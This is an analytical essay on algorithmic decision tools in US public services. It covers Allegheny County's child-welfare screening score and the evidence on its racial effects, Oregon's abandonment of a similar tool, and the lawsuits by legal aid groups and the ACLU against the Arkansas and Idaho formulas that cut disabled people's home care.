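Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score. The county built the tool for a second group of reports, which cover neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, and hotline staff decide whether to investigate these. They made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the hotline took in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

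Suppose a teacher calls to say that two brothers come to school hungry and unwashed. A call screener takes the names and addresses and looks up the family. The county's data warehouse links records from its public services. In 2017 it held more than 640 million records from 29 programme areas, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). Before the county adopted the tool, screeners searched the warehouse by hand. Some told evaluators they did this for nearly every report, and others said fewer than half.

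The screener now clicks once, and the tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child. It uses more than 100 factors, including earlier reports about the family, jail bookings and juvenile probation. Earlier reports count even if investigators found nothing, until state law requires the county to delete them. If one brother scores 12 and the other 16, the screener sees only the 16. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation.

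The first version gave each child two scores. One estimated the chance that a court would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate. At the end of 2018 the county replaced this with a second version, which predicts only foster care. If the score is above 17 and any child in the report is under 16, the county now investigates unless a supervisor overrides this and explains why in writing. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the county does not investigate unless somebody overrides that. Staff decide all other cases using their own judgment.

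Staff overrode the first version often. The county published these results for December 2016 to November 2018:

| Score category | Reports that staff investigated | Investigations that led the county to open a case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mandatory" | 61 percent | 45 percent |
| High | 47 percent | 41 percent |
| Medium | 42 percent | 37 percent |
| Low | 31 percent | 35 percent |
| No score | 23 percent | 29 percent |

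Investigators never saw the score, so the last column is a fair test of it. They opened cases only slightly more often for families with higher scores. They also opened cases for more than a third of the low-scoring families they investigated. But investigators could look up many of the same old records that the tool had counted, so their decisions were not fully independent of that data.

Showing only the highest score in a household makes a high score more likely for large families than for small ones. If each child had a 15 percent chance of scoring above 17, and the chances were independent, a family with one child would have a 15 percent chance of a household score above 17, and a family with four children would have a 48 percent chance. Siblings share much of their history, so their scores tend to be similar and the true difference would be smaller, but parents would still be at a disadvantage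 for having more children.

### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but its records rarely show abuse directly, so the risk score predicts foster care placement instead. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts this long-range prediction with the work of hotline staff, who want to know whether a child is safe now.

One objection to this stand-in is that a tool trained on the agency's past removals may simply predict what the agency will do. The county answers that a judge decides on foster care after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This only partly answers the objection, because judges rule only on families the agency has investigated and brought to court. The county came close to conceding the objection to its other prediction, repeat reports. It had defended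 these as independent because they came from the community, but it dropped them in the second version, partly because Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage.

The developers checked the scores against hospital records, which do not depend on the agency. Among children who scored 20, the highest score, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-harm or attempted suicide, about 21 times the 0.03 percent rate among those who scored 1. This is good evidence that the score reflects something real in children's lives, but more than 99 percent of the children who scored 20 had no such visit.

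The county reports that the second version of the tool is 76 percent accurate, up from 70 percent. This figure is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a child who later went into foster care than to one who did not; guessing at random would achieve 50 percent. It does not measure the share of high scores that are right, which a parent with a high score would want to know.

Some call screeners also doubted the score. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), the first evaluation the county commissioned, includes a survey of 18 screeners. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk, and 13 said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. One complained that "the score frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Three did not use the score because they had made up their minds before they generated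 it.

Some of this scepticism may have protected families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) finds that when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports something similar from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions at an unnamed agency. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context. The workers in these studies were not resisting algorithms on principle.

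### The county's case for its process

Few American agencies have done as much as Allegheny County to show that they adopted an algorithm responsibly. In 2014 the county invited proposals and received 15. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Development and the first evaluations cost $1,185,424, just over a third of which went to the evaluators.

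Before the launch, the ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the plan and approved it. They argued that it would be ethically questionable for a county that could predict risk more accurately to choose not to. Their argument is strong, because staff were already judging families on hurried searches of the same records. When the developers tested past decisions against the model, they found that staff had declined to investigate a quarter of the children with the highest scores. Nine in ten of those children were reported again within two years. Staff had also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those investigated led to foster care. A better way of choosing which cases to investigate could spare some families an investigation and reach some children sooner.

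The county calls the ethics review independent, but the bibliography in Hornby Zeller Associates' evaluation lists Dare as a co-author, with Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, of the 2012 New Zealand study that gave the county the idea. A parent could reasonably have expected a reviewer with no part in the earlier work, though Dare's involvement does not make the review's argument wrong.

The county has also been open about its failures. In late 2017, screeners who were short of staff and overwhelmed by calls began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before generating scores. A week or two later, some of the reports sorted as least serious turned out to have high scores. The county's Department of Human Services admits it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It also published a correction when it found that it had overstated the accuracy of the tool's first version.

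The model excluded race because including it did not improve accuracy. Black children still scored higher on average, since many of the records the tool uses reflect earlier unequal treatment. Through the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored 15 or more, compared with 39 percent of white children.

### Who came to the meetings

The county says community engagement "has been a priority" and reports six meetings about the project. Three early meetings were for "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU.

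According to Hornby Zeller Associates, advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups" attended presentations. After the launch, its evaluators interviewed about a dozen people, half of them from the county's child welfare office. The outsiders were service providers, advocates, people from foundations and a family court judge. The judge could not examine the algorithm but supported the tool and trusted the people who had presented it. Another outsider said the presentation had not changed in two years.

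Pandey and Saxena read eight of the county's documents on the tool and found that the families it scores appear only as subjects of data, never as participants. No parent who had gone through an investigation is named or quoted. Pandey and Saxena argue that the county let professionals who serve families stand in for the families.

Pandey and Saxena's account is slightly too harsh. The consumer groups may well have included parents, or people who could speak for them. Pandey and Saxena present the meetings as discussions about data ownership, but the evaluators also record a discussion of whether the tool would preserve or worsen racial and economic inequality. Presenters replied that it should make decisions more consistent and leave less room for screeners' unconscious bias. The record contains no answer to the more basic complaint that the county was treating signs of poverty as signs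 of danger. The meetings fall between informing and consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

The timing of the meetings limited what any attendee could influence. The county's 2014 request for proposals had already asked for predictive analytics, so by the first meeting the question was how to build a model rather than whether to build one.

### Workshops with the developers, 2018

Two years after the launch, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped ask affected people what they thought. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, report on workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families with experience of child welfare agencies, agency employees and service providers. The organisers presented scenarios based on particular design choices and recorded how comfortable participants were with each.

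The main finding was that people who distrusted the agency were also uncomfortable with its algorithms. Toi Āria, a New Zealand organisation that helped run the workshops, summarises the proposed remedy as greater transparency and better communication.

In one scenario, participants approved of offering a young mother home visits. But they considered it threatening to tell her that mothers like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child to foster care, and they were "wholly opposed" to mentioning a statistical tool, according to Chouldechova.

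The participants liked the service but disliked the score, which is a problem for the view that transparency will win people over. An agency could please them by using the score without telling them, but that would not be transparent. It could also offer visits to every young mother, and then it would not need a score. That second option raises the question of whether the tool is needed at all, and workshops about how to design and explain a tool are a poor place to pursue it.

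### Workshops that questioned the tool itself

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of any agency so they could ask whether such tools should exist. They held seven workshops on Zoom with 35 people. Fourteen said they were parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked in child welfare or trained for it, with some overlap. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers recruited some of the parents through an organisation of affected parents, whose leaders helped run two parent-only workshops.

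Each workshop opened with ten minutes on how the tools work, followed by an hour of discussion and a design exercise in which everyone wrote down at least four ideas. Asked in a survey whether current tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 people disagreed, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

Parents described investigations as punishment. One had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. She expected a score to be one more thing to fight: "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system." Workers feared that if they ignored a high score and a child then died, the score would be evidence against them. That could push them to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

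The director of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that six earlier cases on a family's file show six times the child welfare agency failed to help. The tool counts those cases as evidence about the parents. Participants therefore suggested using the records to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and the people who make reports.

They had other proposals:

- A tool could tell teachers and doctors, whom the law requires to report suspicions, when a family needs a service rather than a report.
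- Agencies could hire more carefully, train staff better, cut caseloads and have teams make difficult decisions.
- Governments could give families money. A caseworker in California compared the $300 to $400 a month that a mother on welfare might receive with the $1,000 or more that her county paid a foster parent.
- Where agencies kept a predictive tool, lawmakers could limit its uses, as surveillance ordinances do, and forbid it to use postcodes and demographic details.

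Some participants wanted to use predictions to direct help to families, while others expected any service connected to the agency to bring more surveillance. Four agency workers in one workshop agreed that abolishing the child welfare system would be best, but several parents who strongly criticised it wanted a much smaller system instead. One parent wanted to reform the agency and abolish the tools, and two workers wanted the reverse.

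The study shows what informed people say when rejecting the tool is an option, but not how common their views are. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and people with bad experiences were probably more willing to join. They spoke to very few young people who had been in foster care, and very little of the discussion was specifically about Allegheny County. Stapleton and colleagues also concede that working outside the agencies gave them less influence, since "CPS agencies have no reason to listen" to them. Brown and colleagues included developers who could change a tool in their sessions, but did not ask whether to drop it.

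### Three findings on race

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, including Stapleton, compared the tool's recommendations in Allegheny County with staff decisions. If staff had always followed the algorithm, the county's investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percent. Staff cut the gap to 9 percent by considering each family as a whole and allowing for the tool's limits, as Pandey and Saxena recount. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also credits workers with overriding the tool's mistakes.

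The county's evaluators found what seems to be the opposite, that racial gaps shrank after the county introduced the tool. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises their findings.

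The results are compatible because they start from different points. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool on its own. The Stanford researchers compared staff who had the tool with staff before they had it. In the following example, only the gaps of 20 and 9 come from the research, and the other numbers are invented:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
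| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 58 percent | 43 percent | 15 |
| The tool alone | 65 percent | 45 percent | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 54 percent | 45 percent | 9 |

Here staff and the tool improve on each other, which can happen if they make different mistakes. A screener may see that a Black family's long record consists mostly of old, unfounded reports, while a high score may draw attention to a white child whose history the screener would have missed.

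The first Stanford evaluation, published in 2019, provides some evidence for the second half of this explanation. The gap in opened cases narrowed largely because the county opened cases on more white children, while the share of Black children it investigated fell slightly. An official who sees a case as help would say the county was finding white children it had overlooked, while a parent who sees it as punishment would say the county had made things fairer partly by punishing more people.

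The second evaluation has weaknesses that its summary plays down. The summary reports that the racial gap closed entirely for removals from home and by a third for investigations, but neither result is statistically significant. The 92 percent reduction in the gap in opened cases is significant. About a year of the 17 months after the launch fell during the pandemic, when schools closed and teachers saw fewer of their pupils. To allow for other changes, the evaluators also looked at abuse reports, which staff must investigate regardless of the score. After the county began using the tool, new reports rose among the abuse cases but fell among the others, except in the highest-risk group. This difference supports the tool. But the county opened about a fifth fewer cases among both abuse reports and other reports, so something other than the tool probably caused that drop.

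Two outside studies strengthen the county's position. In 2023, Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed Allegheny data with a different method and found that the gap in investigations shrank by 46 percent and the gap in removals within three months by 73 percent, both statistically significant. In Colorado, Mills and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a similar tool and found that it halved the gap in investigations. Because the trial was randomised, the pandemic and other outside events can't explain its result, but it tested another county's tool and staff.

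The ACLU's 2023 re-analysis of the Allegheny tool, *The Devil Is in the Details*, treats the developers' technical choices as policy choices and examines how they affect different groups. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the analysis found that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a tool can score some groups higher than others while the people using it treat those groups more equally than they did before. A narrower racial gap also would not show how the tool affects disabled parents, since the county's evaluation did not compare households by disability.

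On balance, the tool has probably narrowed the racial gap in Allegheny County, with staff often overruling it. The same evidence weighs against making staff follow it more closely. The county was considering that in 2019 because its rules for the highest and lowest scores had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". If Cheng and colleagues are right, following the tool more closely would have moved the gap toward the 20 percent that the tool would produce on its own.

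### What the county changed

The call screeners who used the tool got it changed. They disliked that the first version ignored the allegation in the call. The developers thought the tool worked better without the allegation, but the county included it in the second version to give staff more confidence in the score.

No document attributes a comparable change to a parent. The second version did stop using public benefits records, which critics had seen as a way of scoring poverty, but the county's stated reason was that its current benefits data no longer matched the historical data the developers had used to build the model. The county also dropped most mental health and drug treatment records because diagnoses were being recorded differently.

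Affected people also cannot contest an individual score. Only call screeners and their supervisors can see it, and the county withholds it from investigators and the courts to avoid prejudicing them. That is a sensible protection, but it means a parent's lawyer cannot show that a wrong score started the case.

The approach has spread. The county began developing a similar risk score for homeless people in 2018. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the Allegheny Housing Assessment predicts jail stays, psychiatric admissions and frequent emergency room visits, and combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10. Another model, Hello Baby, identifies families for early support. A wrong prediction there does less harm, because it leads to an unneeded offer rather than an investigation. Stapleton's participants would probably have preferred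 Hello Baby, though some feared that preventive services would bring more families to the agency's attention. An ACLU survey in 2021 found that 26 states had considered predictive tools in child welfare.

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The department has apparently announced no finding. In October 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the tool as in use on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and said the county had helped other places consider tools of their own.

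### Oregon's withdrawal in 2022

In 2018 Oregon's child welfare agency began using a screening algorithm modelled on Allegheny's. In May 2022 it told staff that they would stop using it at the end of June. The Associated Press reported that the agency wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. Weeks earlier the AP had publicised the research by Cheng and colleagues on Allegheny, and Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had raised concerns about racial bias. The research may have had more effect in Oregon than in Allegheny, although Oregon officials attributed the decision to their own analysis.

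Allegheny County had more at stake in its tool than Oregon did. It had built the first of its kind, was advising others on how to do the same, and could cite favourable evaluations. Oregon was using an adaptation and had a replacement ready, a checklist called Structured Decision Making. A spokesman said the algorithm would not fit the new process. Oregon officials could therefore drop it as part of an improvement, without admitting a failure.

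Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (*The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm being abandoned. The researchers link abandonment to factors such as how visible the criticism is, how the organisation uses the system, and what regulators require. Critics of both child welfare tools had national press coverage and neither agency was under a court order to stop, so publicity and regulation do not explain the different outcomes well. Johnson and colleagues also warn that organisations may never make public some of their reasons for dropping a system.

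Parents had no documented part in Oregon's decision. In St Paul, Minnesota, however, parents and teachers organised against a plan to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system and blocked it, according to Stapleton and colleagues. That plan was still a proposal, whereas Allegheny's critics faced a tool that staff already used and that the county had paid to evaluate.

Oregon's replacement, a checklist called Structured Decision Making, still scored families. Several of Stapleton's participants had used it or knew people who did, and some preferred such checklists to predictive models. Others said that workers manipulated the answers to get the result they wanted. One caseworker had been trained to override the checklist only when a family's strengths reduced the risk, but admitted to overriding it "all the time" to turn a ten-day response into an immediate one.

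## Arkansas and Idaho: disabled people and legal aid against cuts in home care

Parents in Allegheny County could not appeal a risk score because it only advised hotline staff. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho had a stronger legal position when software cut their home care. They received that care through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and courts treat such a benefit as a kind of property that due process protects. Lawyers in both states won court orders against the cuts, mostly by showing that officials had not followed proper procedure, but getting a better system has proved much harder.

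### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays aides to help elderly and physically disabled people at home, so they can stay out of nursing homes. The state estimated that it would cost about $18,000 a year per person, compared with about $50,000 in an institution. Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help the person needed. That year the state gave its nurses a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but they still set the hours themselves.

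In January 2016 the nurses lost that power. They still asked the questions, but a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) now sorted each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same weekly hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm for people who cannot afford a lawyer, reported in its 2017 client guide *ARChoices* that the state had chosen the hours for each group and had admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

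For each activity, such as eating or turning over in bed, the nurse picked a number from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). The software also considered diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and problems such as pressure sores and weight loss. The rules for combining all this ran to 16 pages, but a simplified example shows how much could depend on one answer. Suppose the software only adds up the scores for four activities, then allots 46 hours a week to people with 20 points or more and 35 hours to people with 15 to 19. Someone whose score fell from 20 to 19 would lose 11 hours a week. The programme did allot 46 and 35 hours to some people, but the points and cut-offs here are invented.

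| Activity | One nurse's answer | Another nurse's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning over in bed | 5 (maximal assistance) | 5 (maximal assistance) |
| Getting on and off the toilet | 6 (total dependence) | 6 (total dependence) |
| Using the toilet | 5 (maximal assistance) | 5 (maximal assistance) |
| Eating | 4 (extensive assistance) | 3 (limited assistance) |
| Total | 20 | 19 |
| Weekly hours | 46 | 35 |

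The nurses disagree slightly about how much help the person needs at meals, and this changes the person's home care by 11 hours a week. Under the old system, a nurse who was unsure between the two answers could have chosen 42 hours.

When the state reviewed the change in May 2016, it found that 47 percent of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. It gave no figures for the size of the cuts or of the increases others received. About 100 people came to Legal Aid within a year. Most of them had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of those hours. People with the worst cuts were the most likely to look for a lawyer, so these figures are a poor guide to the average cut, but they suggest that some of the most disabled people lost the most.

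### Ethel Jacobs and the wrong group

Ethel Jacobs of West Helena was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides bathed, dressed and fed her while her son was at work. The new system cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week. Over five working days, that is a cut from just over nine hours a day to seven, which is shorter than most people's working day even without the commute.

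Legal Aid sued for her in federal court. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who invented the algorithms, examined her case for the trial in October 2016. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), he found that the state's software was sorting people incorrectly and had put Jacobs in a less severe group than she belonged in. The state had hired an outside company to turn his method into software.

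Nobody at the Arkansas Department of Human Services could have noticed the mistake in the software. Craig Cloud, who headed the division that ran ARChoices, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of no one in the department who could. A nurse who thought 35 hours looked wrong for a bedridden woman with dementia could not have found the mistake, and the same software was sorting everyone else in the programme.

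Correcting the code would have moved Jacobs to the right group, but she still could not have found out what justified that group's number of hours, because the state had lost the data.

### How the lawyers and their clients organised

One person in the programme wrote to the state asking it to turn the system off and go back to assessment by people, a request that opens Johnson and colleagues' study of abandoned algorithms. Legal Aid's campaign demanded much the same. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a first-person account of the campaign, Legal Aid's lawyer Kevin De Liban describes how the lawyers sued in federal and state court and, at the same time, explained the algorithm and its odd results to the public, organised the elderly and disabled people whose care it had cut, and gave journalists information for their stories.

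Clients' accounts were especially important because the department did not regularly count the people whose care it had cut. Calls to Legal Aid were one of the few records of who was losing care and what they went without.

Legal Aid's client guide, subtitled "Fighting the 4,000 Cuts", is a toolkit for individual cases. It advises people to prepare for the nurse's visit by keeping a dated record of falls and hospital trips, gathering medical records from the past year and writing down anything they might forget to mention. During the visit, they should ask what the possible scores are, have a relative or carer present and refuse to be rushed. If the nurse's report contains a wrong answer, they can challenge it with their own testimony, other witnesses and a doctor's statement.

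The guide's most urgent advice is to appeal a cut within 10 days. The deadline is 30 days, but people who appeal within 10 keep their old hours until the hearing. The guide includes a letter they can copy to request this. It also warns that people who lose the hearing will owe the state for the extra care. The state cannot take their Social Security or Medicaid to recover the money, so they can pay what they can afford.

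The guide advises anyone whose letter did not explain the cut to start the hearing by asking the officer to dismiss the cut for that reason, and it provides the wording. A client could thus make the same argument about notice that Legal Aid was making in court, without a lawyer or any knowledge of the algorithm. The guide also advises people whose relatives were providing the lost care to log what the relatives did, how long it took and what still went undone.

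### Suing over notice and rule-making

To prove that a formula gives the wrong number of hours of care, a plaintiff needs the formula, the person's data, an expert and some agreement about the right number. Winning will probably lead to a corrected formula. To claim inadequate notice, a plaintiff needs little more than the letter that announced the cut. Pi and colleagues advise others who contest AI systems to frame a challenge in terms of procedural rights and not only as a technical dispute.

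The federal case succeeded only in part. In a July order, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas refused to stop the state from using its questionnaire or running ARChoices as a whole. After the October trial, he ruled for Jacobs on notice. The court's *Judgment* (2016) required the department to restore her hours unless it gave her specific written reasons for the change. He rejected her other main claim, that the state lacked clear standards for setting hours.

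The ruling applied only to Jacobs, though the department promised on the record to correct its letters to everyone. Legal Aid announced that more than 7,000 people could "rest easier". That was too hopeful, because the department could still make a cut after explaining it properly. By the following year, Legal Aid was telling clients in its guide that the victory had fixed some issues but not everything. It had offered three times to negotiate over its clients' remaining problems, and the department had refused. Because Legal Aid had not won every claim, Judge Marshall awarded it half of the $151,560 it requested in fees, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

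In January 2017 seven people in the programme filed a second lawsuit, in state court. Arkansas agencies must give public notice of a new rule before they adopt it, so that people can object. The plaintiffs argued that the department's notice had not properly disclosed the switch to the algorithm. If they were right, the rule was invalid for everyone, not only for them.

In Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the seven plaintiffs said the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. The harms they described included going without food, lying in soiled clothes and a greater risk of falling, according to a summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In February Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from reducing their hours while the case continued. The department appealed, and in November the state Supreme Court upheld the order.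 The justices agreed that the harm was irreparable and that the plaintiffs were likely to win. They also ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

On 14 May 2018, Judge Griffen issued a final ruling that the notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in method. He barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly.

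### The case for an objective tool

The Arkansas Department of Human Services defends the algorithm as an objective tool, and states that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use one. This is a serious argument, because two nurses may disagree about the same person, and nobody should get less help because a strict nurse happened to visit. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid held firmly to this view after the ruling. One of its officials, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that nurses therefore could not set the hours. Arkansas could not simply go back to the old system, which clients had asked for.

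But the algorithm removed nurses' judgement only from the last step. Nurses still decided whether a person needed "extensive" or "maximal" help, and the software then treated their opinion as a measurement. A consistent formula can also give everybody too few hours. The state needed evidence that each group's hours met the needs of the people in it, but it had lost what evidence it had.

### The emergency rule and the end of RUGs

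Within days of the May ruling, the department proposed an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm, and a council of state legislators approved it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The weakness of a procedural victory is that the agency can then follow the procedure and end up with the same system.

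Judge Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department seemed to have avoided the ruling "by running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The department had already stopped using the algorithm at the end of 2018, three years after it began. De Liban credits the court, which threw it out, and the legislature, which told the department to get rid of it. Because the department could have adopted the rule again with proper notice, the legislature's instruction probably did more than the ruling to make the withdrawal permanent. The publicity and the clients' stories presumably helped persuade legislators, though the evidence for that comes from the campaign's own lawyer.

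### Arkansas's next algorithm

On 1 January 2019 Arkansas replaced RUGs with the Arkansas Independent Assessment. According to *Elder v. Putnam*, a federal court opinion, a nurse employed by the company Optum asks the questions and an algorithm uses the answers to place people in tiers. The tier determines whether a person qualifies for services. The state then decides which services those who qualify will get and lists them in an individual plan.

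The change gave officials more room to fit services to the person, but it also meant that the algorithm decided whether people were eligible for any care. The new system classed 30 percent of the people in the programme as ineligible, according to De Liban's continuation of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Many lost their care immediately, before they had a chance to appeal. De Liban writes that Legal Aid told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. People who had just won a due process fight with the department over notice had to start another over hearings.

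### Idaho's trade secret

The Idaho programme serves adults with developmental disabilities who could live in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. Each person gets a yearly budget and plans services within it. In 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare began using a new formula and sent people notices of lower budgets. Some of them sued, alleging cuts of up to 40 percent. When the department was asked how it had calculated the cuts, it claimed that the formula was a trade secret.

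The ACLU of Idaho took the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in January 2012. The department soon changed its position and offered to show the budget information to the 12 residents who were suing if they signed a confidentiality agreement. They refused (Associated Press, 2016). Signing would have let them check their own budgets while several thousand others in the programme still knew nothing.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year in assistance, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. An order included in ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* also required the department to give people copies of their calculations and show how it had arrived at the formula. In the 168 legal cases studied in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), plaintiffs without access to the evidence almost never won, though the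 study cannot show that access would have changed the result.

### What the formula contained

Once the formula was public, anyone could follow it. An assessor visited the person, usually with a relative or guardian present, and filled in a six-page form about disability, mobility, feeding, dressing and similar needs. The assessor then typed the answers into a program. For using the toilet, the choices were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and each had its own dollar amount. The program began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one plaintiff, K.C., for 2011–12:

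| Entry | Change | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting sum | | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Other additions and deductions followed until the program reached a final budget. The arithmetic was easy, but the trouble lay in the dollar amounts, which the department had calculated by running statistical software on past participants' records from 2009 and 2010. It started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into the software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original number.

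The department replied that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. A small sample can work well if it resembles the whole group, but the missing records were not a random selection. The department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, probably because of a change in record-keeping there. Judge Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control.

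The department itself estimated that the formula gave some participants too little. One manager put the share at up to 15 percent, and Snow put it at up to 10 percent. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge noted that both claims could be true, and hundreds of people still had too little. Under an older procedure, which the department had abolished, officials could review a budget by hand, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with bad budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so this does not mean that the formula was wrong 62 percent of the time, but it does show that the reviews had been catching many mistakes.

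The department had never checked how many people received too little money, and it had not recalculated the formula each year, as it knew it should. A manager, Jean Christensen, testified that the department had always intended to test the formula but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the lawsuit.

### The due process ruling

In March 2016 Judge Winmill applied the Supreme Court's standard test for due process. A court weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes and whether better safeguards would prevent them, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. The plaintiffs stood to lose care that kept them out of institutions, and the formula made many mistakes. The outcome then depended on whether people could get those mistakes corrected.

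Appeals offered participants little protection. An official could raise a budget on appeal only to protect the person's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. People whose appeals failed at this stage received no explanation. A hearing usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of preparation. For 859 participants, who had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative at home, the department expected service coordinators to help without pay for the extra work. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that somebody filed an appeal if no one volunteered, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

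The assessment also used a published test whose scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The assessor had to copy the scores by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets. Participants could look at the test booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. Judge Winmill ruled that this made it impossible to prove a scoring mistake, and that a protective order could safeguard the publisher's interests.

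The judge ordered the department to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons for refusing an appeal, and make sure each person had a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also held that the formula itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process.

The Idaho plaintiffs therefore challenged the accuracy of the formula, which the Arkansas lawyers had largely avoided doing. They succeeded by treating its inaccuracy as a procedural wrong. They had to prove only that the state had taken money away using a formula it had built badly and never tested, not what anyone's correct budget was. The work was still expensive, and the judge awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 for four years of it, including the cost of investigating the formula, which the department had tried to exclude. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair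 the formula, so the judge told the department to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers.

### A settlement still waiting for its formula

The judge approved a settlement in January 2017. The department agreed to replace the formula and aimed to finish within about two years. Until then, participants' budgets would stay at the highest level they had received since July 2011. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, Medicaid now pays trained representatives to help with appeals, and participants can request their full assessment booklet.

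The department missed the original date and then a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, and was nearly ready to introduce it when federal officials told it to run the old and new assessments side by side as a condition of extra pandemic funding. It decided to wait until the condition expired, and did not look for money to run both or ask the judge for more time.

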